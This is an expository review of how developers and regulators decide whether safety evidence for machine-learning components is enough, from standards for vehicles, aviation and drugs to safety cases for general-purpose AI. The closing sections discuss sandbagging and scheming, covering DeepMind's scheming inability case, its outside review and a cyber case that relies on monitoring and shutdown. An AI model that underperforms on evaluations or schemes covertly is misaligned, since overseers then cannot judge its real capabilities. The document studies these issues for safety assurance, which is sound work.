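The operator could narrow the operating domain instead. If a fence along the route cut encounters from 10 an hour to one in 100 hours, the camera could miss 1 in 1,000 people and stay within the budget of 1 dangerous miss per 100,000 hours. But collecting 2,995 encounters on the fenced route would take about 300,000 hours. The operator would have to stage them or record them elsewhere, and then argue that they resemble encounters with people who climb fences, so fitting a lidar is probably easier.

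| Design | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lidar stop | Representative trials, extra trials on rainy nights, relabelling and staged trials of both sensors | Testing can reach the target, and the lidar's log would soon expose a false claim |
| Fog defeats both sensors | The same, with more joint trials, plus a tested visibility sensor that stops the bus in fog | Most joint failures happen in fog, and avoiding it costs less than proving a better camera |
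| No lidar | No release on test results; fit a lidar, or fence the route and stage the trials | No affordable set of techniques can support 1 in 1,000,000 |

### What people accept as enough

The operator bases its choices partly on a numerical target, such as 95% confidence in a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. An outsider can repeat the calculation, and the developers can't easily explain away a failed test. A target works best when it is feasible to run enough tests to check it and the measured rate closely tracks the harm. The typical mistake is to forget what the number leaves out. For example, a detector can meet this target by passing 2,995 trials without a miss, even if none of them included an electric scooter.

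Where nobody can measure a failure rate, people often match the rigour of the work to the risk, as the integrity levels of ISO 26262 do. This directs effort to the components that could do the most harm, and an auditor can check whether the developers did the work. This approach is a good basis for confidence when long experience has linked the work to safe results. Without that experience, a team can complete every step and still not know how often its detector fails.

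Another approach is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If the bus already meets its numerical target, but the developers find that a cheap lens wiper would halve its misses in the rain, this principle still gives them a reason to fit the wiper. Kläs and colleagues consider the principle especially useful when the target is lenient, and give the example of a warning that helps an operator avoid mistakes. Even an unreliable warning may be better than none, so almost any product would meet such a target, but developers should still remove the faults they can. However, the best practicable system may be too dangerous to use. The camera on the bus without a lidar could be the best anyone can build and still miss far too many people. Developers may also overestimate the cost of an improvement they would have to pay for.

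Decisions can also rest on expert agreement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driverless-taxi company Waymo approves a new version of its system. Waymo uses twelve criteria, including predicted collision rates, tests of collision avoidance, compliance with traffic rules and cybersecurity. The specialists responsible for each method report their results, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. They weigh the results qualitatively because nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into a single number. No criterion is sufficient alone for approval, though a single event has sometimes blocked a release.

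A group of experts can take account of a strange incident that fits no formula. It can also limit the release, for instance by leaving out dense fog, starting with a few vehicles or capping the total mileage. A mileage cap keeps down the expected number of accidents, but it does not reduce the risk to a pedestrian who encounters one of the vehicles. Experts who work together may also share a blind spot, and outsiders cannot easily check their judgement. People outside the teams that run the methods write Waymo's safety case, partly to counter confirmation bias. The people involved in the assessment use their expertise to set the targets, which Favarò and colleagues do not publish in their paper.

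These grounds work better together. Kläs and colleagues ask for both a numerical target and all reasonably practicable improvements, and experts can help judge what the trials left out. But when a target is too demanding to confirm by testing, none of the other grounds can replace it. For example, a panel of experts cannot tell a detector that misses 1 in 1,000,000 people from one that misses 1 in 10,000.

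### Choosing a model that is easier to argue for

Developers can sometimes reduce the evidence they need by using a simpler model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) describes a component that uses tyre noise, recorded by microphones in the wheel housings, to detect whether the road is dry. The car adjusts its chassis controls accordingly. Mistaking a dry road for a wet one only makes the car more cautious, so the single safety requirement was that the component must not report "dry" on a road that isn't. An earlier version had no such requirement because the rest of the car limited its influence. The engineers wanted to relax those limits to get more benefit from the component, which meant it had to meet level B of ISO 26262.

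The model learned a typical set of sound measurements for a dry road, called the prototype, and a formula that adjusts the prototype to current conditions. In use, it calculates how far a new sound is from the prototype. It reports "dry" only if the distance is below a threshold, and "not dry" otherwise, including when the evidence conflicts.

This model helped the argument because engineers could inspect the prototype and judge whether it looked like the sound of a dry road. The distance also changes smoothly, so a small change in tread depth cannot drastically change the result the way a small change in input sometimes does in a neural network. The team could therefore leave many intermediate cases out of its road tests.

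The environment was comparatively simple too. The engineers traced the sound to three influences: the tyres, the road surface and the medium through which the sound travels. Even so, the possible combinations were too many to test, and experts had to thin them out, for example by testing only the smallest and largest tyres. The team then chose evidence for each objective:

- Analysis of the model, to find its strengths and weaknesses.
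- Simulation with added noise, to test its robustness.
- Structured tests, to cover the known influences and earlier problem cases.
- Drives on test tracks and public roads, to look for anomalies that the list of influences could not explain.

Many tests already existed from the earlier version, but nobody had planned them around these objectives, and they left gaps in the argument.

Burton and colleagues call the resulting case convincing, but they are judging their own project and recommend an outside review. They report no error rates, and could not say how detailed the list of influences must be or which statistical result would justify ending the tests. The model also performed poorly on completely new types of road surface, and the adjustment formula sometimes moved the dry prototype towards the sounds of a wet road. Still, the engineers could find these weaknesses by examining the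 model, and they expected a deep neural network to be much harder to argue for.

A simpler model can be the safer choice even if it makes more mistakes. Suppose that a complex detector for the bus misses 1 in 10,000 people if the claim about it is true, and the assessors are 90% confident in the claim. A simpler detector misses 5 in 10,000, with 99% confidence. If either claim is false, the detector misses 2 in 100. The overall chances of a miss are

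complex: 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0021,
simple: 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0007.

This has limits. Nobody can describe all pedestrians with one prototype image, and *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* points out that a model too simple for its task overlooks relationships that matter. For the bus, it makes more sense to give the safety-critical decision to a simple lidar function that brakes for any solid object in the path. The neural network can then handle the harder job of recognising people early enough for a smooth stop, with a target that is much easier to meet.

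### Signs of a badly chosen set

If developers start with the tools they have, they usually end up with several techniques for some doubts in the table and none for others. For example, five techniques may address the detector's average accuracy while none addresses the lidar's failures in fog. To find techniques chosen this way, a reviewer can ask which result from each one would have delayed the release. If the developers can't name one, they probably ran the test because it was available.

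Developers who choose a limit after seeing the results can always pick one that the system meets. Suppose that the bus's detector misses 3 people in 2,995 encounters, and the developers then announce a limit of 3 misses in 1,000 encounters. The data support that limit with 95% confidence. But if the detector had missed 6 people, the developers could have announced a limit of 4 in 1,000, and the data would have supported that too. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle, and a reviewer of the bus should ask for a dated record showing that its developers did the same.

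Many results may also come from a single dataset. In Huang's study, the agent never broke the rule against making several calls in one message. If all 456 runs are treated as independent, the violation rate is below 0.66% with 95% confidence. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and Huang counts only the tasks as independent, which raises the limit to 2.6%. The bus's developers might likewise report recall, calibration, robustness and the results of a failure search, all from the same recordings with labels from the same firm. A reviewer can set aside every result that would be worthless if those labels were wrong, and check whether the rest still support the claim.

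## What standards and regulators ask for

The operator of the invented bus may decide that its tests are enough, but it will usually also have to convince a certification body or a regulator. Standards define what is enough in several ways. They can list recommended techniques, or set objectives and name an accepted way to meet each one. They can also tie the amount of evidence to how much a decision relies on the component, or call for a written argument from developers about their own system.

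### Lists of recommended techniques

Where a table in ISO 26262 offers alternative methods, developers must choose an appropriate combination, which may include methods outside the table, and give a rationale for it. The standard accepts a rationale based on the listed methods, so developers who follow the table have little to explain. Similarly, under IEC 61508, developers who leave out a highly recommended technique should give their reasons and agree on them with the assessor.

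This works only if the techniques reveal as much about a neural network as they do about ordinary code. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, lists seven conventional techniques that do not directly apply to typical learned components. O'Brien works for exida, a company that assesses and certifies safety-critical products. Four of the seven illustrate the problem:

| Technique | What it shows for ordinary software | Why it fails for the bus's detector |
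|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to code | The software fulfils every requirement | No part of the network corresponds to "detect wheelchair users" |
| Code coverage analysis | The code does nothing that the requirements don't call for | Almost any image runs nearly all of the code |
| Static code analysis | The code follows the coding rules | The behaviour comes from learned weights, which coding rules don't cover |
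| Unit testing | Each building block works as expected | Nobody has specified what a single neuron should do |

A team could work through all four, pass an audit, and still not know how often the detector misses people.

### Objectives with an accepted way to meet them

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes "acceptable means of compliance" alongside its requirements. Applicants can use these without having to defend their method, or use another method if they show that it meets the same requirement.

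EASA is now writing such rules for AI. It published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with means of compliance and guidance. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers both AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The work builds on an EASA concept paper that asks applicants, among other things, to quantify how well a model generalises to new data.

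Industry is writing its own process standard, which will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on the subject since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's page about the committee lists 31 December 2026.

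An accepted means of compliance moves the job of justifying the method from the applicant to the regulator, who therefore needs to know at least one method that is good enough. For the bus, a regulator could easily write the objective "The test data must represent the route", but an accepted way of meeting it would have to specify how many encounters the operator needs and in which conditions. No single number suits every design, since the bus needs 2,995 trials with a separate lidar stop and 3 million without a lidar. A regulator could instead publish the formula and the conditions under which it is valid, such as independent trials and correct labels. Applicants would still have to argue that their trials meet those conditions.

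### Evidence matched to the use

ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard for computer models used with medical devices, starts from the question the model should help answer. Developers describe the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering that question. They then judge the model's risk by how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A riskier model needs more rigorous evidence. The standard does not specify pass marks, so developers set their own goals and justify them.

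The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the same idea in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about drugs. Applicants define the question and the context of use, assess the model's risk, and plan how to establish its credibility. They then carry out the plan, document the results and any departures from it, and decide whether the model is adequate.

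In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which patients can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The model's influence and the possible harm are both high. In another, an automated system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before releasing them, so the model has less influence and poses less risk. If a model proves inadequate, the applicant can collect stronger evidence or reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence to the decision.

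Adding a lidar to the bus has the same effect, because the camera no longer decides alone whether the bus stops. The FDA's framework would rank the camera as less risky with a lidar than without one. But developers cannot tell from a ranking that the target should be 1,000 times more lenient, or that the two sensors may fail together in fog. They need the kind of calculation that produced the bus's targets.

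### Why ISO/PAS 8800 asks for an argument

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), a publicly available specification, which is a preliminary form of standard. It covers AI in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds and focuses mainly on machine learning. It explains that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for the development process or the product that would bring the risk low enough, because the uses of AI and their safety requirements vary too much and the technology changes too fast. It therefore concentrates on principles for a project-specific assurance argument.

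ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two older standards to learned components but doesn't replace them. Developers still use ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and they still identify the vehicle's hazards with those two standards.

Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, describe the assurance case as central to ISO/PAS 8800. Its clause on assurance arguments covers their context, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the finished argument. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a software vendor's summary, adds that work on the argument comes at the start of the development cycle, so developers can use it to decide which requirements and evidence they need.

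Other clauses supply much of the content. The University of York researcher Richard Hawkins wrote a worked example for the British Standards Institution (BSI), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which sets out many of the binding requirements. Among other things, developers must:

- justify that the component's safety requirements are reasonable
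- justify that the chosen type of AI can meet them
- support with an argument the effectiveness of the chosen combination of architectural and development measures
- trace the requirements for the data to the safety requirements
- give every test case criteria for passing and failing
- tell the team responsible for the whole system if the component meets its requirements only for some inputs.

The requirement about the combination of measures is close to what Burton and colleagues wanted in 2019, but it concerns design measures, which can be architectural, such as a backup sensor, or part of development, such as training on extra images. For test cases, developers must use "an appropriate combination" of four methods from ISO 26262: analysing requirements, dividing inputs into equivalence classes, testing boundary values, and guessing likely errors from experience.

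These methods need adapting for a neural network. A tester who puts all pedestrians in dark coats into one class assumes that the network treats them alike, but it may detect one and miss another standing in front of a hedge. Boundary values, which are easy to choose for speed, are hard to choose for a pedestrian's appearance. Developers therefore still need a confidence argument to explain why their combination of methods is appropriate.

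### Numbers and qualitative reasons

*Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025) gives an example of how the specification treats numerical requirements. In the example, the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian in two successive images must stay below 1 in 1,000,000 per hour. Developers may be unable to compute this probability for a learned component because the range of possible inputs is too complex, so they replace the requirement with two others. The network must complete a stated amount of driving without such a double miss, and the developers must show that the data contain a sufficient variety of pedestrians.

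The two requirements address different weaknesses. By the formula used for the bus, supporting the rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours without a double miss, or more than 340 years of non-stop driving by one car. A shorter test supports the rate with less confidence. Varied data can make it more plausible that the result holds for other pedestrians, but it doesn't make up for the lost confidence by any measurable amount. Anyone who uses variety to justify a much shorter test should state how much confidence the shorter test loses.

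A draft of the specification that ISO circulated in August 2024 also covered assurance claim points, the places where a confidence argument attaches to a safety case. An annex section on using them to increase confidence gave one example each for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. These resemble the three kinds of assertion that Hawkins and colleagues distinguished in 2011. The published edition keeps an annex with an example argument, but the annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance that developers don't have to follow.

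A general threshold for confidence would be hard to set. Diemert and Weber ask why an assessor should accept 0.93 but not 0.92, and warn that people may misread 0.93 as a 7% probability that the system will fail.

The performance target that the argument starts from can also be wrong. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already derived the component's targets from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. The paper argues that existing standards don't achieve this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The bus's target of 1 in 1,000 came from a calculation of this kind, and the argument for its detector would be worth little if that calculation were wrong.

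The top claim may also be too weak. Mickle and Nelson report that ISO/PAS 8800 defines AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors, in line with ISO 26262. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, compares this to calling food non-toxic, which doesn't mean anyone would want to eat it. Koopman thinks a system can meet this standard just by not being dangerous enough to be recalled. The bus operator can set a higher standard by adding separate claims about particular groups of people, such as wheelchair users.

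UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, also relies on a safety case. *Safety, Verification, Certification, and Formal Methods for AI/ML-Based Autonomous Vehicle Systems* explains that the standard prescribes topics the case must address, such as risk analysis, testing and data integrity, instead of a development process. This makes topics harder to overlook, but the people writing the case still have to work out how much evidence each one needs.

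### From requirement to evidence in the BSI example

Hawkins' example for BSI uses the same stop-sign detector that illustrates AMLAS. The example covers one round of development and only some of the specification's requirements.

Engineers start with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They combine this with the number of signs it will meet to get the permissible probability of missing one sign. They then consider how many images the car needs to recognise a sign and how far away it must start braking. From this they derive the requirement that the component detect a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

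Hawkins doesn't give the permissible number of missed signs, so readers can't check the last step. A per-frame rate can also hide complete misses, as it can for pedestrians. A component could meet the requirement and still never detect 1 sign in 20, or 5 of the 100 stop signs that a car might pass in 1,000 miles. The team could prevent this by adding a limit on signs that are never detected.

The false-alarm requirement forbids the component from detecting a nonexistent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this would allow false alarms in 98% of frames, but Hawkins presumably means at most 1%. At ten frames a second, even 1% would average one false alarm every 10 seconds, so the rest of the system must not brake because of a single frame.

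The team combines the requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold in all the listed conditions. These include four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of surrounding light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Next come five requirements for the data:

| Requirement | What the team does | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The images resemble those from the vehicle's camera | Uses a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | The cameras may sit at different heights or angles |
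| All signs are British | Takes German images and removes signs that Britain doesn't use | This can't supply British signs that Germany lacks |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if part is hidden | Trains the labellers and checks random samples | Labellers and checkers may overlook the same signs |
| Each kind of sign is equally common | Merges rare wildlife warnings and uses fewer speed signs | The component can't learn to tell the merged signs apart |
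| The data include every viable combination of conditions | Adds artificial fog, rain and glare | The network may react differently to real weather |

Meeting the last requirement would take many more images, most of them probably artificial. The six conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Some aren't viable, but each kind of sign must appear in all the others, and the collection has only about 1,200 images per kind (about 52,000 images of 43 kinds). One image per combination would also give little evidence of how often the component fails there.

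The team then adapts a network from an autonomous truck, trains many candidates and picks one with a good balance between missed signs and false alarms. People who didn't take part in development create the verification data. They add images at the extremes of each condition, and images with combinations of conditions that experts consider hard for drivers or that caused trouble for earlier autonomous systems. These choices resemble boundary testing and error guessing, so the specification's methods can still be useful when adapted.

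The team pays special attention to fog because the component should spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The team uses the DeepCert method to increase artificial haze until the component fails. The chosen model keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

This result is useful, but the argument from it to the claim is missing several steps. Hawkins doesn't convert 0.5 into a visibility in metres, so it's unclear whether the component passes at the fog level labelled "high" in the requirements. There is also no measurement of how well drivers spot the same signs. DeepCert was introduced as a method for image classifiers, and Hawkins doesn't explain how its guarantees extend to a detector, which must also locate the sign. The example also doesn't include the number of verification images or a statistical bound on the result.

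If the component fails in thicker haze, the specification requires the team to report this to the engineers responsible for the whole car. Hawkins suggests that those engineers might restrict the car to a certain level of fog. They would need the visibility in metres to do so, because the car can't measure a haze setting from an image editor.

### International specifications and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of January 2024, applies across industries. It sorts AI by how a system uses it and by how well existing safety standards fit the technology. In Class I, developers can apply the existing standards. In Class II, they can't fully apply them, but they can identify the properties they need and methods to achieve them. In Class III, they can't identify such properties and methods.

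A neural pedestrian detector could be in Class II or III, depending on whether the available methods are good enough. To classify it, developers have to argue that their methods achieve the required properties, which is much the same task as writing a confidence argument.

O'Brien notes that the report contains no requirements, and expects the next version of IEC 61508 to turn the report's content into requirements. Mickle and Nelson expect a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to replace the report. In June 2026, Ansys still described the 22440 document as upcoming.

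The ISO/IEC 42119 series deals with testing AI. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers formal methods, simulation, and evaluation (including statistical analysis and benchmarks) as complements to testing. The draft explains when simulation is suitable, how to measure calibration, and how results from these methods can suggest further test cases. It deliberately doesn't prescribe one approach for all AI systems. ISO referred it back to the committee in October 2025 after a vote on the final draft, and it was still unpublished in April 2026. Developers could use it to learn what a technique does, but it doesn't require them to justify why the techniques they chose are enough together.

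The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to the intended purpose. It also requires appropriate accuracy and robustness but gives no figures. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the details. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards and were still drafting them late that year.

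The Act doesn't apply these requirements directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The Commission must take the requirements into account when it makes rules under those laws, and EASA's proposal is part of this work for aviation. The duty to set thresholds in advance would also stop the bus's developers from choosing a limit after seeing the results, though they could still choose a lenient one beforehand.

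### How far the 2019 proposal has got

Burton and colleagues wanted standards either to explain what each recommended technique contributes or to let developers use any combination they can justify. The documents differ in how much justification they demand:

| Document | Status | What it asks about the combination of techniques |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Standard, 2018 edition | A rationale, which can rely on the listed methods |
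| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | An argument for the design measures, and an "appropriate combination" of methods for test cases |
| UL 4600 | Published standard | A safety case that covers the prescribed topics |
| EASA's proposal | Put out for comment in November 2025 | The accepted means of compliance, or a justified alternative |
| FDA guidance | Published as a draft in January 2025 | A plan that matches the model's risk |
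| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Guidance only |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Back with the committee since October 2025 | A description of methods |
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024 | Metrics and thresholds set in advance |

ISO/PAS 8800 has gone furthest towards letting developers justify their own combination of evaluation techniques. It is linked to the 2019 proposal partly through Hawkins, who co-wrote the proposal and belongs to the BSI committee that mirrors the responsible ISO subcommittee. But the specification explicitly requires an argument about a combination only for design measures, and assurance claim points entered its draft only as guidance. A developer could probably comply with the wording on test cases by listing several methods and calling them appropriate, though a good assessor would ask for more.

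There has been less progress on explaining the techniques. The requirement on test cases lists four methods but not the conditions under which each is good evidence for a neural network. Developers have to look for those conditions in research papers.

Assurance cases are also spreading to other fields. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, discusses them in *Annexe 5*, and ISO (2025) has published a framework for using them in health software. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) recommend ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim measure for other industries because little of it is specific to cars. Their firm, Critical Systems Labs, works on safety-critical systems, but they give no example of an aerospace project using it.

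### Latitude and false assurance

Critics can object that argument-based rules give applicants too much latitude and lead to inconsistent decisions. Suppose the bus operator submits 2,995 encounters without a miss. One assessor accepts them, while another demands 598 on rainy nights. Both can defend their decisions, because the rules require a convincing argument but don't define "convincing". If the operator may choose its assessor, it has a reason to pick the less demanding one.

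Standards for assurance cases don't necessarily prevent this. The first edition (2011) of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance — Assurance case* required a case to have certain contents and a certain structure, but set no requirements for the quality of the contents. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) has since replaced it. O'Brien sees the openness of ISO/PAS 8800 as good for innovation, but reports no agreement on how to show that a developer has reduced the risk enough. Burton and Herd (2023) note a debate about whether a convincing safety argument is possible for functions as complex as camera-based obstacle detection.

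A fixed list of techniques would make decisions more consistent, but a poor choice of technique could make them all wrong in the same way. If a committee had written such a list in 2018, neuron coverage would have been an obvious replacement for code coverage, since researchers had proposed it the year before. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues reported that higher neuron coverage was a poor guide to finding defects. Developers would have spent money on raising the number, and assessors would have treated it as evidence of safety. Removing the technique from the standard could have taken years.

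The lists in older standards avoided this problem because they drew on long experience, which nobody has with learned components. Even held-out testing, the best-established technique, can give the wrong answer if the data come from streets unlike those where the system will be used. At present, endorsing a useless technique seems more dangerous than letting assessors reach inconsistent decisions, because assessors can compare their decisions and correct them.

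Standards can also limit the latitude without fixing the techniques. They could require every case for a perception component to address certain doubts, such as wrong labels, dependent trials, rare conditions and sensors that fail together. They could also require applicants to agree on pass marks with the assessor before testing. The FDA's draft already encourages early discussion of the plan, and UL 4600 already prescribes topics while leaving the choice of techniques open.

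Certification bodies could measure the inconsistency among assessors by giving ten of them two versions of the same case for the bus, one that relies on good evidence and one with a hidden flaw, such as labels from a network trained on the same data as the detector. If half of the assessors approved the flawed version, its approval would depend on which assessor read it, and the certification bodies could add that flaw to the list of doubts that every case must address.

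## Applying the method to general-purpose AI models

The standards for vehicles and aircraft are written for components with a fixed job, which a language model doesn't have. The same model may write poems, look for security flaws in a program or, as an agent, carry out a long series of actions with tools such as a web browser. Developers can still state a claim and ask what each test shows, but they can't reuse the steps that depend on the bus having one route and one task.

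### What a language model lacks

Users choose the conditions in which they use a general-purpose model, so nobody can list those conditions the way an operator can list the route, weather and speeds of the invented bus. The model also has no stable operational profile. Suppose a developer samples 2,995 of last month's requests and finds no dangerous answer. The developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of last month's answers were dangerous. That limit doesn't cover requests from a criminal who signs up next month, or from a company that connects the model to its payment system. It is also weak for a popular product, because at 100 million requests a day, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 means nearly 100,000 dangerous answers a day.

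*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds three more difficulties. People discover what a model can do after training it, rather than specifying it beforehand. Evaluators often have no agreed correct answers, so they argue that the model does no worse than the people or software it replaces, but those may never have been certified either. A business that builds on another company's model can't freeze the version it tested, because the supplier may change the model without notice.

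Developers can avoid some of these problems by making a claim about the model's abilities. For example, if a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the number of people who ask it to doesn't matter.

### Inability arguments

An inability argument is a case that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, whereas in a control argument developers accept that the model has this ability and rely on safeguards to stop it. To argue inability, developers describe how the harm could happen and identify an ability the model would need. They then devise safe proxy tasks that require the same ability and show that the model fails them.

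Claiming that a model lacks an ability reverses the usual role of success and failure. When the bus's detector finds a pedestrian, the success is direct evidence of an ability. When a model fails to break into a practice network, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. These are failures of elicitation, the evaluators' effort to bring out a model's best performance. The model may also have done badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Failures therefore can't prove an inability claim, however many there are, though one success on a realistic task can refute it.

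Such claims of inability also stop being true as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports on tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of a new language model. Anthropic judges that this model could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so the company can no longer argue that the model is unable to contribute to that harm and has to rely on safeguards. It still judges that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, though "with some uncertainty".

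### A cyber-misuse case in numbers

In 2025, Steve Barrett and five colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* starts from a published template whose top claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One of the two claims supporting it is that the model would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, even without safeguards. The evidence includes test results, such as a score no higher than that of a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" on a set of tasks.

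The other claim is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so this claim relies on a quick response. Barrett and his colleagues filled in hypothetical details for a fragment of the case. The fragment claims that the company can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, because:

- monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day
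- the team revises the safety case within five days
- the company takes the model offline within one more day.

Each of these claims has a piece of evidence and a statement of why the evidence applies, for example that an emergency drill resembled a real emergency. These make six components, and the seventh is that the three activities follow one another without delay.

The researchers gave the three pieces of evidence invented confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80%, and chose values for the other four components too. Multiplying all seven gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim, and adding up the doubts guaranteed none. They then asked how high the seven values would have to be, if all were equal, for 95% confidence overall:

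multiplying: 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927,
adding doubts: 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929.

Every component needs about 99.3% confidence, and these components are a small part of the whole case. In an argument with 132 pieces of evidence, the typical number in Diemert and Weber's comparison, each piece would need about 99.96% confidence if all had to hold.

The study also tried a new way to obtain such numbers, based on the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Here, 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acted as the experts, in 40 roles such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. They answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

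The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, although the humans had more recent information. The panel then estimated how likely each of eight doubts about the cyber case was to be right. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut a model down and 71% for the doubt that cyber risks may outpace monitoring. The eighth was 19%, for the doubt that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Ten repetitions of the procedure gave similar estimates, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

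Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and 50 copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes. Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated. The seven estimates may be similar because the model gives about the same probability to any plausible worry. The researchers could check this by asking the panel about the opposite statements. If "monitoring will keep pace with cyber risks" also scored about 70%, the estimates would be useless, because a statement and its opposite can't both be 70% likely.

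Barrett and his colleagues expect developers to resolve most of the eight doubts with more work, so the estimates don't describe a finished case. They also note that the 99.3% result assumes every component is necessary and the doubts about them are independent, but monitoring, revision and shutdown may rely on the same staff and budget. The method also penalises thorough authors, who tend to write more steps. Assessors can correct for this by hand, but this adds subjective judgements. Several separate arguments for the same claim might do better than a single chain. They leave open whether any practical method could reach the confidence needed when harms could be catastrophic, although they found that trying to produce the numbers can improve a case.

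If assessors doubt that monitoring will catch new attacks in time, Assurance 2.0 requires them to estimate the resulting risk. Even with perfect arithmetic, they would have to estimate the damage from attacks that nobody can yet describe. The study suggests putting more emphasis on resilience, so that less depends on foreseeing the attack.

### DeepMind's scheming case and its outside review

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The company argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using and watching it. It cites five tests of stealth and eleven of situational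 awareness as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument with Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They first read the case and wrote down their doubts separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then examined the case's scope, listed ways the model could cause harm, searched for defeaters, weighed the evidence and wrote three countercases. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review illustrates the method but is not a neutral trial of it.

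The reviewers found the claim vague. It didn't define severe harm, and "internal deployment" could mean within DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold for severe harm at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers then disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, from which DeepMind had concluded that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. They cited two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and may have cost the UK alone $2 billion. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's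 loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers made six criticisms of the evaluation evidence:

1. The model may have been sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledges this possibility but does nothing to rule it out, so the results show only the least that the model can do.
2. The awareness tests are narrow. Nine of the eleven test whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers count about three distinct tests.
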